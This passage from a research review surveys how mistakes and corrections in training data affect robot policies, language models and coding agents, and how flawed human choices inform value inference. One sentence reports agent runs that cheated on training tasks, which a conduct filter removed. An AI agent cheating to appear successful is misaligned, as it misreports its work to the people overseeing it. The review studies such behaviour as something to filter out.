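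*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates more directly how each demonstration affects the results. The method runs a trained policy, scores each attempt as +1 for success or −1 for failure, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions the robot took. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, and badly if it did the same for failed ones. These estimates come from an influence function, which approximates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without retraining the model.

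One of their experiments shows why a clean-looking demonstration may be the wrong one to keep. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations did this by sliding the bin, and the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers selected demonstrations by influence, the robot succeeded in 84 to 88% of trials. Methods that scored demonstrations on general quality did not fix the problem, because picking the bin up involved more varied movement, which they wrongly scored as poor quality.

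The less tidy demonstrations were the useful ones in that case only because the test conditions had changed. On a rope-tying task that required precision, adding a quality score to the influence score improved the results further.

The best amount to delete also varied widely. On a simulated lifting task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. On a harder two-arm task, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations beat a published policy trained on all of them. But on the nut-and-peg task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, whereas Chen and colleagues had benefited from discarding between 16 and 67% of their demonstrations for the same task.

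A difference between the two sets of demonstrations may explain this. Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with scripted ones that used other techniques, some of which were unreliable for the robot. Agia and colleagues used demonstrations from people of varying skill, whose differences may have given the policy useful variety. They suggest that low-quality data does less harm, and may even help, on tasks that tolerate imprecision.

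### Finding the demonstrations to delete

CUPID and Demo-SCORE need the robot to attempt the task many times. Many simpler scores need only the recordings, and developers often use them hoping that jerky or unusual demonstrations are the harmful ones. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven scores by putting known defects into 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated pick-and-place task. Some defects were subtle, such as a tremor or shaky movements. In a separate test, the defect was one serious error, in which the gripper opened too early and dropped the object.

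The table shows four of the scores. Detection is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen clean demonstration above a randomly chosen defective one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the demonstrations each score selected in the dropped-object test.

| Score | Detection, subtle defects | Detection, dropped object | Success after selection |
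|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of movement | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Unusual action statistics (isolation forest) | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Agreement with the average path | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Distance from the most similar demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| No selection | | | 36.0% |
| Perfect selection | | | 62.7% |

Smoothness usually ranked demonstrations with dropped objects above those without, so it was worse than chance at detecting them. The isolation forest, which looks for outliers, found nearly all the subtle defects but did no better than chance on the serious defect. Detecting defects did not guarantee a better policy. Agreement with the average path detected dropped objects fairly well, but filtering by it produced a policy barely better than one trained on all the demonstrations.

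The differences in detection were stable, but the success rates come from only three training runs in a very simple simulator. The fall from 36.0% to 27.3% for smoothness is within the variation between runs. Bedi also chose the defects so that one kind would show up in the actions and the other only in the arm's path or what happened to the object. This makes some of the failures unsurprising.

The faulty demonstrations also contained no recoveries, which is a more serious limit for studying what deletion removes. The arm dropped the object and did not go back for it. The best score in the table penalises demonstrations that differ from their neighbours. A demonstration with a rare and useful recovery would also differ, so filtering by this score might well delete it.

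A defect usually occurs at one point in a task, so a second audit, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), tested scoring each phase separately. On three simulated tasks, it used whichever score worked best for each phase and averaged the rankings. This strategy was never the best of the three tested, and it was the worst on two tasks. On one of those, its success rate was 22.7%, compared with 48.0% for using the same score in every phase. Bedi's explanation is that the defect appeared only while the arm was lifting the object, so averaging diluted the one useful ranking with three irrelevant ones.

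The explanation is plausible, but the numbers are unreliable. One strategy's success on the second task ranged from 0 to 100% between training runs, and the paper's text and table give conflicting accounts of how the unfiltered policies performed. The design also limited how much any score could help. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean and each strategy kept 60, so at least 44 of those 60 were defective even with a perfect ranking. The method scored phases separately but still discarded whole demonstrations.

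### Scoring seconds instead of episodes

Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-RM*, scored each moment of a demonstration so that they could remove a fumble and keep what the operator did well. They trained a model on videos of successful demonstrations that they had sped up, slowed down and partly reversed, so that it learned to estimate how fast a task was moving forwards or backwards. A score of 1 means the average pace of the demonstrations, 0 means no progress, and a negative score means that the task is going backwards. They then deleted the one-second stretches of action that ended with a score below a threshold and gave faster stretches more weight.

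The researchers tested this on folding T-shirts that started in a crumpled heap. They used the length of a demonstration as a rough measure of its quality, and made three training sets that allowed progressively longer demonstrations. Each policy had 20 trials, with a limit of four minutes per trial.

| Longest demonstration allowed | Successes, ordinary cloning | Successes, segments selected | Folds per hour, ordinary cloning | Folds per hour, segments selected |
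|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 31.6 | 56.3 |
| 90 seconds | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1.5 | 27.4 |
| 120 seconds | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0 | 16.3 |

The poor results from ordinary cloning are some of the clearest evidence against keeping everything. The longer demonstrations contained more hesitations and recoveries, and a policy that imitated them all almost never finished in time. Some of the failures may be due to slowness rather than an inability to fold, since the two successes with the middle set took more than three minutes on average. Even with selection, the longer demonstrations made the policy worse. The best result came from filtering whole episodes by length and then filtering segments.

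Selecting segments also worked better than selecting whole demonstrations when both methods kept the same amount of data. Using about a third of a mixed training set, the segment method succeeded in all 20 trials and folded 44.6 shirts an hour. DemInf, which selects whole demonstrations that are varied but predictable, succeeded in 18 trials and folded 25.3 shirts an hour. The gap was smaller in a simulated task of putting bottles in a bin, where the segment method binned 290 bottles an hour, DemInf 271 and ordinary cloning 237.

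This progress score looks incompatible with RaC. Pulling a snagged hanger out of a collar moves the task backwards, so a filter for progress would tend to delete the recovery and keep only the new attempt that follows. Yu and colleagues may have been able to do without such segments partly because of their task. A dropped T-shirt lands on the table, where the robot can pick it up again, and that counts as progress. A robot that has to withdraw a hanger before it can try again may need the backward movement too. Nobody has yet tested the progress filter on a task like that, so this explanation is a guess.

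In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues argue that models which assume steady progress can overlook both local mistakes and the actions that repair them. In their method, ReTVL, people mark some of the moments when an operator retries. A model learns from comparisons of nearby moments to give scores that fall around a mistake and rise during the repair. A separate part of the training keeps the scores in line with overall progress. The scores determine how much each segment counts in behaviour cloning, so that errors count for less and useful corrections remain. The researchers report that this worked better on real robots than using progress-based scores.

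### Which mistakes were worth keeping

Recoveries were worth keeping without any label, as long as the failing actions that led to them were absent or had little weight. The failing actions helped only when they were labeled as bad, and the label had to apply to a short stretch of action rather than the whole episode. It was best to delete pauses, aimless movements, and techniques that people could manage but the robot could not, at least from the data used in the final stage of training. Chen and colleagues recommend their filter only for that stage, because deleting demonstrations can narrow the range of situations that a policy can handle, and earlier training may benefit from the wider range.

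None of these experiments isolates operators' recoveries from their own mistakes, which an ordinary filter removes. The recoveries in RaC followed the robot's mistakes, and Hu and colleagues argue that this made them useful, because errors that people stage may not resemble the ones a policy makes. The T-shirt experiment included operators' own mistakes and recoveries, but mixed with hesitation and slow work. To measure the effect of these recoveries, researchers would need to cut only those segments from a set of demonstrations, replace them with the same amount of ordinary material, and then test the robot from positions in which something has already gone wrong.

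The experiments also provide little evidence about how people balance speed against care, because they mainly measure policies' success and time. An operator may slow down near a glass because it could break, but a score based on the pace of progress would treat this the same as hesitation. Deleting slow segments could then make a robot less careful than the people who taught it, whereas deleting risky ones might make it too cautious.

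## Language models: mistakes and corrections in mathematics and agent tasks

Writers delete their false starts, so ordinary text, like ordinary robot demonstrations, contains few recoveries from mistakes. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding corrected mistakes to the training data would make a language model better at mathematics. Developers now teach self-correction mainly through reinforcement learning, but the experiment is still a good starting point because the researchers controlled every mistake in the data.

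### Corrected mistakes in synthetic mathematics

A program generated school-style math word problems about things like the number of backpacks in a school. Each step of a solution names one quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. The arithmetic is easy, so the main mistake is starting on a quantity before its inputs are known. To create a mistake, the program inserted the name of such a quantity at the start of a step, followed it with a marker meaning "go back", and then gave the right step. It inserted mistakes with a fixed probability, sometimes several in a row.

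Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on these solutions. Every model trained on the same number of tokens (words or word fragments), so a model whose data had more mistakes saw fewer problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. "Hardest problems" refers to a test set whose problems needed 23 operations, while the training problems for that set needed at most 15. The last column is for a kind of mistake that is easier to generate, which is explained below.

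| Chance of a mistake before each step | Average, all tests | Hardest problems | Average, with fake mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 78.3 | 91.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 78.8 | 94.1 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 81.7 | 95.5 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 95.1 |
| 40% | 96.4 | 90.2 | – |
| 50% | 97.5 | 94.5 | 74.6 |

Models trained on data with a mistake rate of 20% went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. Suppose that a step has two correct continuations and eight wrong ones, and that half the training examples have a mistake there. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most likely continuation will pick a correct one. At a rate of 50%, the models went back two to four times per problem, but they solved more problems than any of the others.

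The researchers also tried excluding the mistaken words from the training objective, so that the models read the mistakes without learning to produce them. At the 50% rate, this made the models go back less often but barely changed their accuracy, which averaged 97.7%. Robotics researchers, by contrast, usually avoid training on the movements that led to a failure.

The difference may arise because the program chose its mistakes at random from everything that could go wrong, while people's mistakes are more alike. If half of all pupils forget to carry the same digit, the wrong continuation becomes as likely as the right one, and a model trained on their work could well learn the same mistake.

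The results with fake mistakes fit this explanation. To make these mistakes, the program inserted a step from later in the same solution too early, which requires no understanding of the problem. Fake mistakes worked about as well as the others at low rates, but at a rate of 50% they made the model much worse than one trained on clean solutions. This is probably because there were few later steps to choose from, especially near the end of a solution, so the mistakes were concentrated on a small number of continuations. Some of the inserted steps were not mistakes, because they could already be calculated at that point.

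### Spotting a mistake is easier than correcting it

Models trained only on clean solutions often had the information needed to spot their mistakes. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on such a model's internal activity just after it named a quantity. The classifier was 99% accurate at telling whether the quantity was ready to calculate. It caught about 60% of the model's actual mistakes, which are rarer and harder to detect. After naming a quantity, the model can concentrate on that one instead of considering many candidates.

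The researchers had the model try again whenever the classifier flagged a mistake. On one set of 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%, whereas training on corrected mistakes could raise it to 95%. Resampling often fails if the model still gives the same wrong step a high probability.

They then tried to teach a model already trained on clean data to correct mistakes, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of extra parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The model started at 91.8% average accuracy. After LoRA fine-tuning with mistakes at the 20% rate, it scored between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, while training on the same kind of data from the beginning gave 96.2%. Fine-tuning all the parameters reached 96.9% but needed as much data as the original training. If large models behave the same way, deleting corrected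 mistakes before the main stage of training will take a lot of further training to undo.

### Do artificial mistakes prepare a model for its own?

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to apply to language models the method that had worked for cars drifting out of their lane. They fine-tuned three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction but not the wrong step.

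Accuracy on multiplication hardly improved. On Sudoku it rose by roughly 10% for two models and not at all for the third. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and let the models continue. Some of these errors were artificial, and others were natural, made by the same base models after training on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, it flagged 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes repeated the original mistake immediately after flagging it.

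The artificial errors were realistic. When Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 of them at each point where a model had gone wrong in a multiplication, the set included exact matches for 95 to 99% of the actual errors. The problem seems to be where the artificial errors are placed. An error inserted at random often lands on a step the model could have done correctly, so the model can easily notice it. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and the model then has to check it with much the same calculation.

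The two experiments differ in several ways that may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues used corrected mistakes from the start of training, and their models could recover by choosing a different quantity to calculate next, without redoing an incorrect calculation. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

A model can also learn the form of a correction without getting better at correcting itself. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on artificial answers that began off-topic, admitted this and then answered properly. With more of these examples, the model tried to correct itself more often, but the proportion of attempts that improved the answer did not change. The researchers were altering the model's internal activity while it answered, which may have limited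 the quality of its corrections.

One response is to train on the model's own errors. Diffusion language models fill in the blanks in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and some can revise words they have already filled in. *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that replacing "capital" with "banana" creates an obvious error, whereas a model's own wrong word fits its surroundings and can cause errors in the words that follow. Its method and the one in *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) both have the model fill in some blanks itself and then train it to recover the original text. This is close to DAgger, except that the corrections come from the original text instead of an expert.

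### How earlier errors make later ones likelier

A language model reads what it has already written before it writes the next word, so a mistake becomes part of its input. If a model gets each step right with independent probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing without error is

ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, it has the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this calculation and then shows that it can be too optimistic, because accuracy per step falls as a task goes on.

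The task needed almost no reasoning. The model received a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn it received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when it had to answer directly, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

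Length alone can make a conversation harder for a model. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had added properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the fraction of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at this length when every earlier answer was right, but they too did worse after errors. This may be partly because models are trained to predict likely text, and a run of wrong answers can make another wrong answer more likely.

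Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for succeeding at the task, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The models also reason through each turn without access to their earlier reasoning, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. In models that do not reason first, removing the earlier turns reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their answers did not fully remove it.

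The result for reasoning models applies to errors in earlier turns, and an error within the current piece of reasoning may be harder to recover from. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting errors partway through models' reasoning and letting the models continue. The models corrected the error in 27% of cases. In the rest, they either ignored it and still reached the right answer or carried it forward to a wrong one.

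None of this shows whether training on corrections makes later errors less likely. The Qwen3 result is the nearest evidence, but it combines reinforcement learning with a fresh start at each turn. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with corrected errors and one without, and put the same fraction of errors into their conversations. (Chatbots face a similar problem when a reply has begun harmfully, which a later section covers.)

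### Wrong answers with mostly sound reasoning

Developers usually discard a model-written solution if its final answer is wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested training on such solutions alone. They had Gemma-2-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, attempt each problem 64 times and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on one group or the other, or on correct solutions written by people. The table shows the best accuracy (%) of the smallest Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters. Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, comes with no human-written solutions.

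| Training solutions | Competition mathematics | School mathematics | Programming | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, correct | 17 | 29 | 22 | – |
| Model, wrong final answer | 19 | 40 | 26 | 16 |
| Model, right final answer | 23 | 38 | 29 | 36 |

Training on the wrong solutions worked better than training on the human ones on every task where both existed. Chandra and colleagues argue that this is because a small model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. At the start of training on competition mathematics, the model's prediction error was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong ones. To test the idea, the researchers had the large model paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the smallest model and from 30% to 37% for one with 9 billion parameters,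 the latter's best result with any training set. However, the paraphrases were only slightly easier to predict than the originals, so another difference, such as a clearer layout, may also have helped.

Filtering by the final answer did harm because it removed so many good steps along with the bad ones. The experiment does not show that the errors themselves are useful. A solution with a wrong final answer can be sound except for one arithmetic slip. The researchers checked ten of the 27-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four had fundamental flaws. The researchers also had the model write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with these lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 23% to 18%, and replacing all of them lowered it to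 8%. On Countdown, where the sequence of operations must be exact, wrong solutions were less than half as good as right ones.

### Using the good parts of failed runs

The same waste occurs with agents, which are language models that work through a task by running commands or using websites. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) started from about 25,000 attempts by strong models to repair software, 61% of which had failed. They examined 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

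Claude 4 Sonnet labelled each step of 5,000 failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful. A separate model with 32 billion parameters was then trained on these runs and on 5,000 successful ones. Harmful steps stayed in the text the model read, but it was not trained to produce them. It was therefore trained to choose a good next step after a bad one, much like a robot trained on an operator's recoveries but not on the movements that made them necessary.

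The trained model solved 32.2% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Training on successful runs alone gave 30.9%, and training on both successful and failed runs without masking any steps gave 28.5%. The gain over training on successful runs alone is only 1.3 percentage points, and Slinko and colleagues report that two trainings with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. In a separate comparison on failed runs alone, with several trainings of each kind, masking harmful steps raised the score from 28.5% to 29.7%, strikingly close to the 30.9% from successful runs alone.

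Claude's labels were also poor. It found only 28% of the steps labeled harmful by hand, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. The student model must therefore have learned to imitate many bad steps. Better labels might increase the gain, but masking the harmful steps in successful runs as well lowered the score to 29.4%, perhaps because it removed too many good steps. The comparison also does not show whether training on 5,000 masked failures helps more than training on 5,000 extra successes, which the original collection could almost have supplied.

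*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) left failed runs unchanged and rewrote their instructions. Suppose a user asks for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent compares seven suppliers but picks one just above the limit. The run fails that task but still demonstrates well how to compare suppliers. One model wrote a new instruction that the run did satisfy, and a second model had to confirm the match before the pair entered the training data. The method still discarded runs with major errors, such as invented observations.

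On web tasks, Ding had 500 successful runs and 3,000 failed ones. About 70% of the failed runs passed the check when paired with a new instruction. Adding these to the training data raised the success rate on unfamiliar tasks by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points over training on successes alone, depending on the model. On a test of using software tools, the gain was 7.6 to 11.4 points. Training on the same web failures with their original instructions gave success rates 12 to 13 points lower than training with the new ones, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation. Starting each failed run with a note that the attempt had failed helped by less than a point. Unlike the labels that helped robots, this note does not identify which part of the run went wrong.

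Relabelling a run with a new instruction keeps the agent's competent work but does not teach recovery, because the mistake is no longer a mistake under that instruction. It can also remove evidence about priorities. The original run showed that an agent should not exceed the user's price limit, but the new instruction may not include a limit.

### Filtering whole runs by outcome and by conduct

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Han (2026) compared 16 training configurations for a coding agent with 7 billion parameters. The data came from 67,074 runs, about 48% of which solved the problem. Some configurations used runs chosen at random, and others used only successful runs or those with the highest quality scores. The score rewarded efficiency and varied actions that made use of earlier results. Models this small solve only about 1% of SWE-bench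 problems, so Han measured how well they predicted the actions in recorded runs, with a lower loss meaning better prediction.

Keeping only successful runs was no better than choosing at random. With 500 runs, the loss was 0.479 for successful runs and 0.474 for random ones, a difference well within chance. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 runs mattered far more, cutting the loss by about 13%. The quality score made a significant difference only at 2,000 runs, where it lowered the loss from 0.387 to 0.373.

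That last comparison tested the models on runs with high quality scores, the same kind of run the filter kept. On a random selection of runs, the filtered and unfiltered models did equally well. On runs with low scores, the filtered model did worse, with a loss of 0.427 against 0.419. The most influential part of the score penalised an agent for getting an error message and then trying something similar. Such loops waste time, but an agent also learns from them what to do after an error, and an agent that gets into trouble will be in a situation more like the low-scoring runs. Han's measure cannot show whether the filtered model would cope worse there, because a model can predict the actions in a messy run well by having learned to make the same mistakes. Accuracy on recordings has already proved a poor guide to how well a car drives.

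The strongest recent evidence for filtering comes from agents that had to complete their tasks. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used example runs from strong models to teach agents to train smaller language models. A conduct filter removed runs that cheated or showed known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at what had gone wrong. An outcome filter removed runs whose final model had not measurably improved.

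The researchers tested the resulting agents on 12 combinations of a small model and a target skill. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the untrained model, and 100 meant matching the developer's trained version of it. The agent scored 5.8 before training, 26.1 with the outcome filter alone, 30.7 with the conduct filter alone and 53.3 with both. Each filter removed runs that the other could miss, such as careless runs that succeeded by luck or careful runs that achieved nothing. More than half of the gain from using both filters rather than the conduct filter alone came from one skill, calling software tools, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

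The outcome filter removed most runs on hard mathematics because they rarely produced a measurable improvement. Gao and colleagues blame this for the agent's weakness on competition mathematics, where it scored zero when trained with both filters. But the agent trained with only the conduct filter, which did not require improvement, also scored zero, so keeping the unsuccessful runs would not necessarily have helped.

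Developers can also get more corrections by choosing harder tasks. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, rebuilt tasks whenever a trial run showed that the materials provided left little difficult work to do. The runs they collected averaged 53 turns and included diagnosing and fixing errors. Training on 2,852 of them improved a model on all 12 benchmarks, but the researchers did not test the effect of removing the corrections.

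### The missing human mistakes

People made none of the mistakes in these experiments. A program inserted the mistakes in the synthetic mathematics and in the multiplication and Sudoku problems. Language models, usually not the ones being trained, made the mistakes in the wrong solutions and failed agent runs. The only human-written material was a set of finished solutions and programs.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model can learn from errors it did not make. When Wu and colleagues added artificial errors late in training, what the model learned transferred poorly to its own errors. A weaker model benefited somewhat from reading a stronger model's errors without imitating them. Human false starts might be less useful, because human writing resembles a model's writing less than another model's does, although paraphrasing could reduce the difference. Testing this would require recordings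 of people solving problems that include their abandoned attempts.

Recordings that include people's corrections could matter more for software than for mathematics. A sum has one right answer, so correcting it shows little about what the person wanted. But a programmer who abandons a quick repair for a slower, safer one has chosen reliability over speed. If both versions pass the tests, a filter that checks only for success cannot distinguish them.

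## Inferring what people want from flawless and from flawed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from choices like the programmer's between speed and reliability. It learns most when people do not always choose the same way, so deleting the choices that look like mistakes can distort the estimate. But flawed choices help only if the learner has a roughly correct model of how people make mistakes.

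### The cost of a scratch

Most methods assume noisy-rational choice and model people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Under this formula, if option A is worth Δ more to someone than option B, they choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

Suppose people moving a table can squeeze it through a narrow door, which saves time but always leaves a scratch, or carry it the long way round. The table below shows how often they avoid the scratch. The last column gives the Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) that would produce each rate p.

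| Time saved by accepting the scratch | Choices that avoid it | Δ in favour of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 2.197 |
| 3 minutes | 60% | 0.405 |
| 5 minutes | 20% | −1.386 |

Each extra minute lowers Δ by 0.896, so it reaches zero at 3 + 0.405/0.896, or about 3.45 minutes. At that point people would accept the scratch half the time, which means that a scratch costs them about as much as losing 3.45 minutes. (If the door scratched the table only half the time, 3.45 minutes would be the cost of the risk, and a certain scratch would cost about 6.9.)

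This estimate depends on the minority choices. A filter by agreement would keep only the majority's answer at each row, so everyone would seem to avoid the scratch at one and three minutes and accept it at five. The learner could then infer only that avoiding the scratch is worth between three and five minutes. If it were still fitted with the original amount of noise, its best estimate would be about 4.15 minutes, a fifth too high, because the filter removed more choices to accept the scratch than to avoid it. With other rates, the estimate could be too low.

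Filtering by conduct does more harm if it deletes every choice that damaged the table. All the remaining choices avoid the scratch, so they fit well with the person considering a scratch as bad as losing 10 minutes, and slightly better with 100 minutes. Nothing in the data puts an upper limit on how bad a scratch could be. If a filter for speed keeps only the quick trips, there is no lower limit instead, and a robot could conclude that scratches do not matter.

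The standard algorithm, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, has this problem. As Osa and colleagues describe it, the algorithm adjusts the weight on each feature of behaviour until its predicted behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. Here the features would be minutes and scratches. If the demonstrations contain no scratches, a noisy-rational model can match them only with an infinite penalty on scratches. In practice, developers limit the size of the weights, but then that limit determines how cautious the robot is.

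Close choices are also the most informative. If the learner knows how noisy people are, the information in one choice about the cost of a scratch is proportional to p(1 − p). A choice at three minutes, where people split 60 to 40, therefore gives about 2.7 times as much information as a choice at one minute. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It infers a reward from preference pairs and treats the pairs that a learned reward misclassifies or scores almost equally as the most informative.

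The minority choices in the table may not be errors. The same rates would appear if every mover were perfectly consistent but they disagreed about how much time avoiding a scratch was worth, with 10% putting it below one minute, 30% between one and three, 40% between three and five, and 20% above five. The movers may also have had unrecorded reasons, such as a taxi waiting outside. Osa and colleagues note that economists reached the same mathematical form by assuming that people choose well but that an observer knows only part of what influences them.

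### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

People also go wrong in systematic ways, such as ignoring the distant future or expecting too much luck. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether these biases make values harder to infer. It used simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred value against the true one.

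A rational simulated person rates each situation by the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. The researchers changed one part of this calculation at a time to create eight biases. One made choices noisy, and two distorted the odds, for instance by making good outcomes seem more likely. Another made losses count differently from gains, and a fifth made people care about the peak of an experience instead of its total. The other three were forms of short-sightedness.

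The first tests used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten situations and two possible actions. Three of the situations each carried a reward of one of four sizes, so there were 64 possible sets of rewards. The learner was given the type and strength of the person's bias, and calculated the probability of each set from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

For seven of the eight biases, there was at least one strength of the bias at which the learner identified the true values better than it could from a rational person. Loss aversion was the exception, and optimism helped most. The researchers compared each bias at its best strength, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the experiment shows that biases can help but not that they usually do.

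Biases can help a learner infer what people want, because rational behaviour is often the same whatever a person values. In one driving simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane that contained two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four weights. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead usually did the same, but went off the road to overtake the front car when the weight on speed was high enough.

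| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the weight (nats) | Match between estimated and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Identifying one of four equally likely weights takes ln 4, or 1.386 nats, so the most short-sighted driver revealed about half of the available information. We would expect this if two of the four weights led the driver off the road, and we would expect the figure for five steps if only one did. The last column, where 1 is a perfect match, comes from a more practical method that searches for a single best set of weights. Its results may be too favourable because the researchers started the search from the true weights.

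Filtering the recordings by the driver's conduct would delete those in which the driver left the road. The remaining recordings would all show much the same merge, so the learner could no longer infer how much the driver cared about speed.

Chan and colleagues also proved two general results. The first is that there are worlds of any size in which perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational way of acting reveals it completely. Suppose one action always pays between £1 and £100 and every other action pays nothing. A rational person always takes the paying action, so their choice doesn't reveal the amount. A person who used a different pattern of actions for each amount would reveal it, though nobody behaves like that.

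The second result is more realistic. In a single choice between two actions, noisy-rational behaviour can reveal exactly the true value among any number of possible values, while rational behaviour again reveals nothing. If the first action is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than the second, a rational person always takes it. A noisy-rational person takes it about 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer can infer the value from the rate.

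This result assumes that the learner knows the exact rates, which would take endless observation, and how noisy the person's choices are. If the learner doesn't know how noisy they are, a rate of 88% could mean a difference of 2, or a difference of 4 in someone twice as erratic. The scratch example avoids this problem because it measures how bad one outcome is relative to another, so the amount of noise cancels out.

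A rational person is still better to copy than an irrational one, as long as the robot faces the same situations with the same abilities as that person. If the situations or abilities differ, knowing what people value becomes important. Chan and colleagues constructed a case in which a rational demonstrator's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, but a robot must know the reward exactly to act well once the effects of its actions have changed.

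### Reading a flaw with the wrong model

In those tests the learner knew the person's bias, but developers rarely do, and this is the main objection to learning values from flawed behaviour. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat biased people's mistakes as random, its estimates became much worse. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess.

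A person walking on a grid with two rewards looks only a few steps ahead and heads for the nearer reward because the other is out of range. A learner that assumes noisy-rational choice concludes that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the other, or more. More recordings of the same walk would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

This is a good argument for filtering. If a developer can recognise a flaw but cannot model it, deleting the affected behaviour may be safer than misreading it. But filtering can also create a wrong model. In the scratch example, the estimated cost rose without limit because the learner treated the filtered choices as a fair sample. A learner designed to account for the deletion would handle the absent scratches as missing data. It would have no estimate of the cost, which is better than a confident wrong one.

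A model of human error can help even when it is only partly accurate. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed the errors were random noise. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) contains one discouraging mathematical result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any steering angle, an arbitrarily small error in the model of that person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person whose bias affects exactly the actions that were recorded.

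The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to values. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate more valuable to them should never make them switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2 / c) × D,

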